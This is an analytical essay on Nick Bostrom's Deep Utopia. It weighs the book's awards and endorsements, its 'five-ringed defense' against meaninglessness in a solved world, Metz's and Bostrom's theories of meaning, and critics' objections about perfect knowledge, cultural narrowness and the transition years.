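Bostrom lists eight awards and "best of" selections for *Deep Utopia* on his website. They include prizes for cross-genre non-fiction and for intrigue, and an honourable mention from the Royal Dragonfly Book Awards for religion and spirituality. The Living Now Book Awards gave it a gold medal for general fiction, according to the American University in Bulgaria's *Book of the Week* (2024). Competitions like these usually charge for entry and give prizes in many categories, so the medals are weak evidence about the writing. The technology publication The Information also put the book among its best AI books of 2024, but that selection reflects its subject as much as its style.

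The endorsements on the same page are enthusiastic and sometimes very short. Elon Musk's full endorsement is "Yeah," which Bostrom may have included because it is funny. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson contributed "Wow." The Economist is also quoted, but the passage from its article only describes the problem of utopia, without praising the book.

The philosopher Thaddeus Metz called the book "Hilarious, poignant, insightful, clever, important", and another philosopher, Guy Kahane, wrote that "the writing is brilliant". Both know the subject well, but neither is a disinterested judge, because Kahane taught at Oxford, where Bostrom worked, and Bostrom discusses Metz's theory of meaning at length. Metz's praise still has some value, because he admired the book even though Bostrom questions part of that theory.

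The most quotable praise came from Kirkus Reviews. The review was published through Kirkus Indie, a programme in which authors pay for reviews, so Bostrom or his publisher presumably ordered it. Kirkus has advertised prices starting at $400, and customers can keep a review private or publish it and use it for marketing. Self-Publishing Advice reports that many independent authors resent paying while traditional publishers get reviews for free. It considers the complaint only partly fair, since Kirkus also earns money by selling subscriptions to agents, publishers and librarians.

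Because customers can hide bad reviews, the published ones will be kinder on average than the full set. But the fee does not buy a place in the magazine. Kirkus's editors choose about forty Indie reviews for each issue, and they chose this one for 1 July 2024. The book also received a Kirkus Star and a place on the magazine's list of the best books of 2024. The reviewer does not seem to have felt obliged to flatter the customer, given the remark about tiring of the three friends after three pages. Bostrom's website quotes the sentence about his energetic prose but not that remark.

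## Does the book answer its own questions?

At the end of Saturday's lecture, the lecturer is about to reveal the meaning of life when a dean stops him. His listeners say the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery", and the three friends go to a party and then home.

The interruption probably comes on page 472, as Jurvetson's review says. Hanson cites page 427 for the same sentence, but he seems to have swapped the digits, since Astral Codex Ten counts 468 pages of lectures. McCluskey suspected that the scene alludes to the end of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, though he found it too cryptic to decipher. The institute closed a few weeks after the book came out, so Bostrom can't have been describing the closure itself. He may have had earlier friction with the university in mind.

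Jurvetson complains that Bostrom leaves his main question unanswered. That is fair about the meaning of life, because Bostrom defines what such a meaning would be but never names one. He does say a great deal about what people in a solved world could live for, though much less about how to weigh what they would gain against what they would lose.

### The five rings of defence

Bostrom calls his answer to deep redundancy a "five-ringed defense". Jacob Williams quotes the phrase in a Goodreads review, and another reviewer there, James, lists the five parts.

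*Hedonic valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. People who can redesign their own minds could feel wonderful all the time, so they would still have bliss even if every other source of value failed. Bostrom asks readers not to reject this just because drugs, the closest thing available today, are a poor version of it. Williams gives this ring the most weight. He thinks a future in which people only enjoyed what their AI caretakers provided could be wonderful.

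*Experience texture* is what an experience contains besides pleasure, such as beauty or understanding. Utopians could give themselves the taste of a great literary critic, or enough intelligence to enjoy art that no present-day human could follow. They might eventually exhaust Shakespeare, but Bostrom points out that some pleasures renew themselves. The 162,330th cup of tea, drunk on a 200th birthday, may be as good as one from a century before. (That is a little over two cups a day from birth.)

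*Autotelic activity* is activity that people value for its own sake. ToSummarise's *New Book Summary* gives games, art and relationships as examples. James tested the idea on his own picture of utopia, playing video games and building enormous structures around stars with his friends. Machines could build the structures without him and produce the feelings directly, so he would have to want the activity itself. He was willing to say that he did, but he found the idea of pushing Sisyphus's boulder with his friends forever much less appealing.

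*Artificial purpose* comes from setting a goal, as in golf. Hammerton notes that AI could design challenges to suit people's enhanced abilities, so utopians need not be passive. People can still pursue a goal that machines could reach faster, just as climbers walk up mountains when they could take a helicopter.

*Sociocultural entanglement* covers purposes that come from other people and from shared customs. The Independent gives the example of a handmade gift. A machine could make a better object, but if the recipient wants something made by a particular friend, only that friend can provide it. Religious observance is similar, because a robot can't fast on someone's behalf. People without a religion might carry out a last wish that a grandmother addressed to her descendants rather than to their machines.

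### The Everest pledge

Astral Codex Ten orders Bostrom's answers by how strict a person is about cheating. Someone who objects only to artificial bliss can turn to art, and someone who also wants drama and possible failure can turn to sport. For people who want to make a difference to somebody else, the reviewer retells a stranger proposal.

One person pledges to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest, using technology to induce the sadness if it doesn't come naturally. The friend now has to climb the mountain to spare that person real unhappiness, and a machine can't do it instead, because the pledge specifies who must climb. The person who made the pledge also benefits, from having helped the friend by giving them a purpose.

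The reviewer finds this "a little gimmicky", understandably, since without the pledge there would be no sadness to prevent. The pledge could also fail in a world where people can edit their moods, because the sad person could cancel the sadness. The two friends would have to rule that out in advance to make the climb necessary.

The purpose is still real in one respect that a golfer's isn't, because once the pledge binds, another person's happiness depends on the climb. But the pledge doesn't show that a manufactured purpose is worth having. The first person does the friend a favour only if it is, so the scheme assumes what a sceptic doubts.

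The reviewer offers the World Cup as a more natural version. Its supporters already care about the result, and nobody has arranged for them to be disappointed to give the players something to do. This is a better case for Bostrom, though most of its strength comes from the community around the game. The reviewer also observes that most people today make no unique or important contribution to the world, so most present lives may fail the same standard that utopian lives fail.

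### Metz's theory and Bostrom's alternative

A purpose can be worth having without being the meaning of a life. On meaning, Bostrom engages mainly with Thaddeus Metz, who holds an objectivist theory, under which feeling that your life is meaningful isn't enough to make it so. As Hammerton explains, one of Metz's requirements is that people orient themselves towards the good in a way that actually produces value.

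Utopians seem bound to fail this test. A surgeon in a solved world might care deeply about her patients, but a machine would treat them at least as well, so her work adds nothing. Bostrom replies that she could still orient herself towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would offer more good things to appreciate than the present world. He asks why that should not be enough.

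Metz and Bostrom disagree about whether meaning depends on what people bring about or on how they relate to what is valuable. Metz's view looks stronger when we compare two people who love justice equally, one of whom frees prisoners while the other reads about it. Bostrom's looks stronger for a campaigner whose cause fails through bad luck, because many people would hesitate to call her life meaningless even though she has produced little.

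Bostrom then offers his own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", which he uses to allow for meaningful lives that Metz's theory would exclude. Hammerton credits the theory to Bostrom, though readers could mistake it for part of Metz's. According to the definition copied out by a Goodreads reader, a purpose is the meaning of someone's life if and only if it is encompassing for them, they have strong reason to embrace it, and that reason comes from outside their mundane existence.

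A nun who devotes her life to God would meet all three conditions if God exists and wants her to live that way. Bostrom varies the story of Sisyphus in several ways to find out what makes it bleak. Sisyphus has an encompassing task but no strong reason to embrace it. The Everest climber has a reason, but the climb takes only weeks, and the reason comes from a private pledge between friends. The pledge could therefore give him a purpose without giving his life meaning in Bostrom's sense.

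Loving the good could fill a whole life, and Hammerton confirms that the theory allows for this kind of meaning. But it would count only if goodness gives people reasons that don't depend on their everyday wants, which philosophers dispute. Bostrom defines what to look for, but the dean ends the lecture before the lecturer can say what he has found.

### Would the gains make up for the losses?

Bostrom also argues that even if utopian lives had less meaning than present ones, they would be so rich in pleasure and beauty that they might be better overall. Hammerton objects that this argument needs an account of how much each kind of value counts, and that Bostrom doesn't provide one.

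One of the book's thought experiments comes close to asking readers for their own figures. As Davis describes it, a coin toss gives the winner a perfect life and kills the loser, and Bostrom asks at what odds the reader would take the gamble. Suppose a reader goes by expected value, counts death as zero and would accept only if the chance of winning were at least 80 per cent. That reader values the perfect life at 1.25 times the life he or she would otherwise have (1 divided by 0.8). This figure measures the reader's preference, which could still be mistaken.

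Readers who already have a theory of value can finish the argument themselves. Williams, who leans towards the view that only pleasure matters in the end, suspects that the search for objective meaning is a bit of a "goose chase". Someone who thinks that no amount of pleasure can replace meaning would reject utopia unless Bostrom's theory of meaning were right. Hammerton points out that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend this theory against its rivals, but adds that Bostrom would probably reply that he never meant to write a technical work on value. That excuses the omission, but Bostrom's optimism still depends on a theory that many philosophers would dispute.

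Hammerton also complains that the book has no proper conclusion. Bostrom never returns to the reasons he gave at the start for taking up the subject, so he doesn't say what readers have learned about their values or the choices ahead. In a press column that Hanson quotes, Bostrom calls the book an exploration of the AI future rather than a conclusion about it, and repeats his comparison with a particle accelerator.

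This is a good defence of writing without a thesis, but physicists publish their results. Bostrom has some results too, and James states them more plainly than Bostrom does. James says Bostrom goes through the usual worries about utopia one at a time and shows that people would be worse off there only if they held some very particular and strict values. A final lecture could have said that and listed the values. Another Goodreads reader was content without such a summary and concluded that "We'll figure it out" if utopia comes.

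### What perfect knowledge would do

The Astral Codex Ten reviewer doubts whether sport would survive if people understood it completely. Success in weightlifting depends on biology and training. If a computer could predict from a person's genes and training plan exactly how much he would lift in two years, only a few people with the best genes would compete, and the winner would be whoever never missed a session. The reviewer imagines one of them losing the gold medal because he skipped training for his mother's funeral. Team games would be harder to predict, but if people had artificial bodies, the richest player might buy the best one.

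This is a stronger objection to watching sport than to playing it. Plenty of people run marathons they have no chance of winning, and a climber doesn't need suspense about who will reach the top. Players could also agree not to look at the forecasts.

The reviewer's argument about religion is harder to answer. Superintelligent people might find out which religion is true, if any. If none is, they would have nothing to worship. If one is, they would know exactly what each act of worship achieves, and going to church might feel like a bureaucratic chore. They would also have no unmet needs to pray about, and could remove their sins by editing their desires. They would still have a reason to honour a grandmother's wish, because it is enough that she made it, but that is a small purpose to build a life around.

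Bostrom briefly suggests zones where utopia does not operate, which might help with both problems. The reviewer extends this idea to places where people give up their knowledge of genetics or God and lower their intelligence until they can't rediscover it. He also imagines someone living as Napoleon for a century with no memory of utopia. People who did this would recover struggle and faith, but they would do so by leaving the solved world for a while, which suggests that the solved world lacks something they need.

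Jurvetson attacks the premise itself because he thinks knowledge can never be complete. New ideas combine old ones, so the number of possible combinations grows explosively. Some processes are also "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to run them step by step. He therefore rejects as "patently false" Bostrom's forecast that objective interestingness will peak around the arrival of superintelligence and later fall to very low levels.

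Bostrom allows that discoveries may continue but expects them to become less and less significant, and an endless supply of ideas would not prove him wrong. A passage that Jurvetson quotes with approval raises another difficulty. Bostrom writes there that even if the world never runs out of patterns to discover, other minds and mechanisms would find them far more efficiently than humans could. Endless ideas would keep the world interesting without making human researchers necessary.

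### Who would live there?

Hanson objects that Bostrom has imagined utopia for people like himself, "leftist academics in rich Western societies". Bostrom says little about honour, conquest or having countless descendants, which people in other times and places have wanted badly. McCluskey agrees and adds that some Eastern traditions discourage attachment to purpose. A person who has stopped needing a purpose loses nothing when machines take it away. McCluskey thinks this is a stronger answer to the whole problem than Bostrom's main ones, and is puzzled that Bostrom mentions it only briefly.

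How much this matters depends on the book's purpose. Bostrom can reasonably start with his readers' values if he wants to find out what those values are. If he wants to prepare humanity to choose a future, he needs to consider people who want other things, including people not yet born. The rings are less narrow than Hanson suggests, since family duty and religious ritual also matter to people who aren't Western academics. But they offer little to someone who wants to conquer others, apart from games and simulations.

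Davis goes further and argues that the inhabitants would not be human. People who could change their bodies and minds at will would want to do so, and would eventually share the universe with other kinds of minds. She finds it odd that Bostrom, a founder of the World Transhumanist Association, never explores how non-humans would fare.

"Never" is too strong, even setting aside the space heater. In a passage Jurvetson copied out, Bostrom considers people who try to match the machines at some task, and warns that they would have to start early and change almost as fast as possible. According to James, their prospects depend on whether the most powerful problem-solving systems can be conscious. If such systems can't be, no conscious being could ever be the best at a practical task, and all its purposes would have to be artificial. If they can, a person might become one and be useful again, but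 the machines that serve everyone else might also be conscious, and people would have to consider their welfare before putting them to work.

### The years before utopia

Jurvetson's most practical objection is that Bostrom spends far too little of the book on people who live with superior machines but still get bored and grow old. Jurvetson expects AI to outperform people long before anyone can safely redesign a human brain or extend life almost indefinitely, because biological research is slow and the side effects may take a century to appear. Bostrom could answer that superintelligence would speed up the research, but there would still be a gap, and the chapter on leisure culture is the part of his book that applies to it.

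In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) gives a reason to doubt that leisure would be enough. He assigns Bostrom's questions to the far future and focuses on the years when many people lose their jobs while others still have them. Philosophers often reply that the unemployed can find meaning in hobbies, family or civic life. Scripter argues that meaning grows out of a particular person's history, so a new source doesn't necessarily make up for the loss of an old one. A translator who has spent thirty years on her craft may come to love gardening, but gardening will not continue the life she was building. The argument applies less to people who grow up in a solved world and never had a career to lose.

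Agatonović (2025) objects more broadly, in the journal *Humanology*, that human meaning and values are intrinsically tied to work and that Bostrom's thought experiment overlooks this. If Agatonović means paid work, children and retired people are counterexamples, and Bostrom discusses both, though he warns that children's happiness is limited evidence about adults. If Agatonović means work in the wider sense of realising oneself through activity, Bostrom has not overlooked the connection, since he spends much of the book asking whether games, art and obligations to other people could take over that role.

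Bostrom's later statements do not supply the answer that the dean cut off. According to index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, he calls today's economy "partial slavery" because people spend so much of their lives doing work they dislike to survive. He suggests that AI could allow a "great retirement" devoted to aesthetic, spiritual and creative activities. The article names no interviewer, though it may draw on his 2026 interview with the journalist Steven Levy about humanity's "big retirement". The idea is close to the leisure culture he had already proposed, and it deals with the loss of jobs better than with the loss of practical reasons for doing anything else.

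Bostrom came closer to the missing answer in The Independent, where he suggested that enhanced minds or AI might one day work out the meaning of life. That would leave less for philosophers to do. In the remarks reported by index.vn, he acknowledged that AI could become better than humans at writing philosophy, and that this could affect his own sense of purpose.
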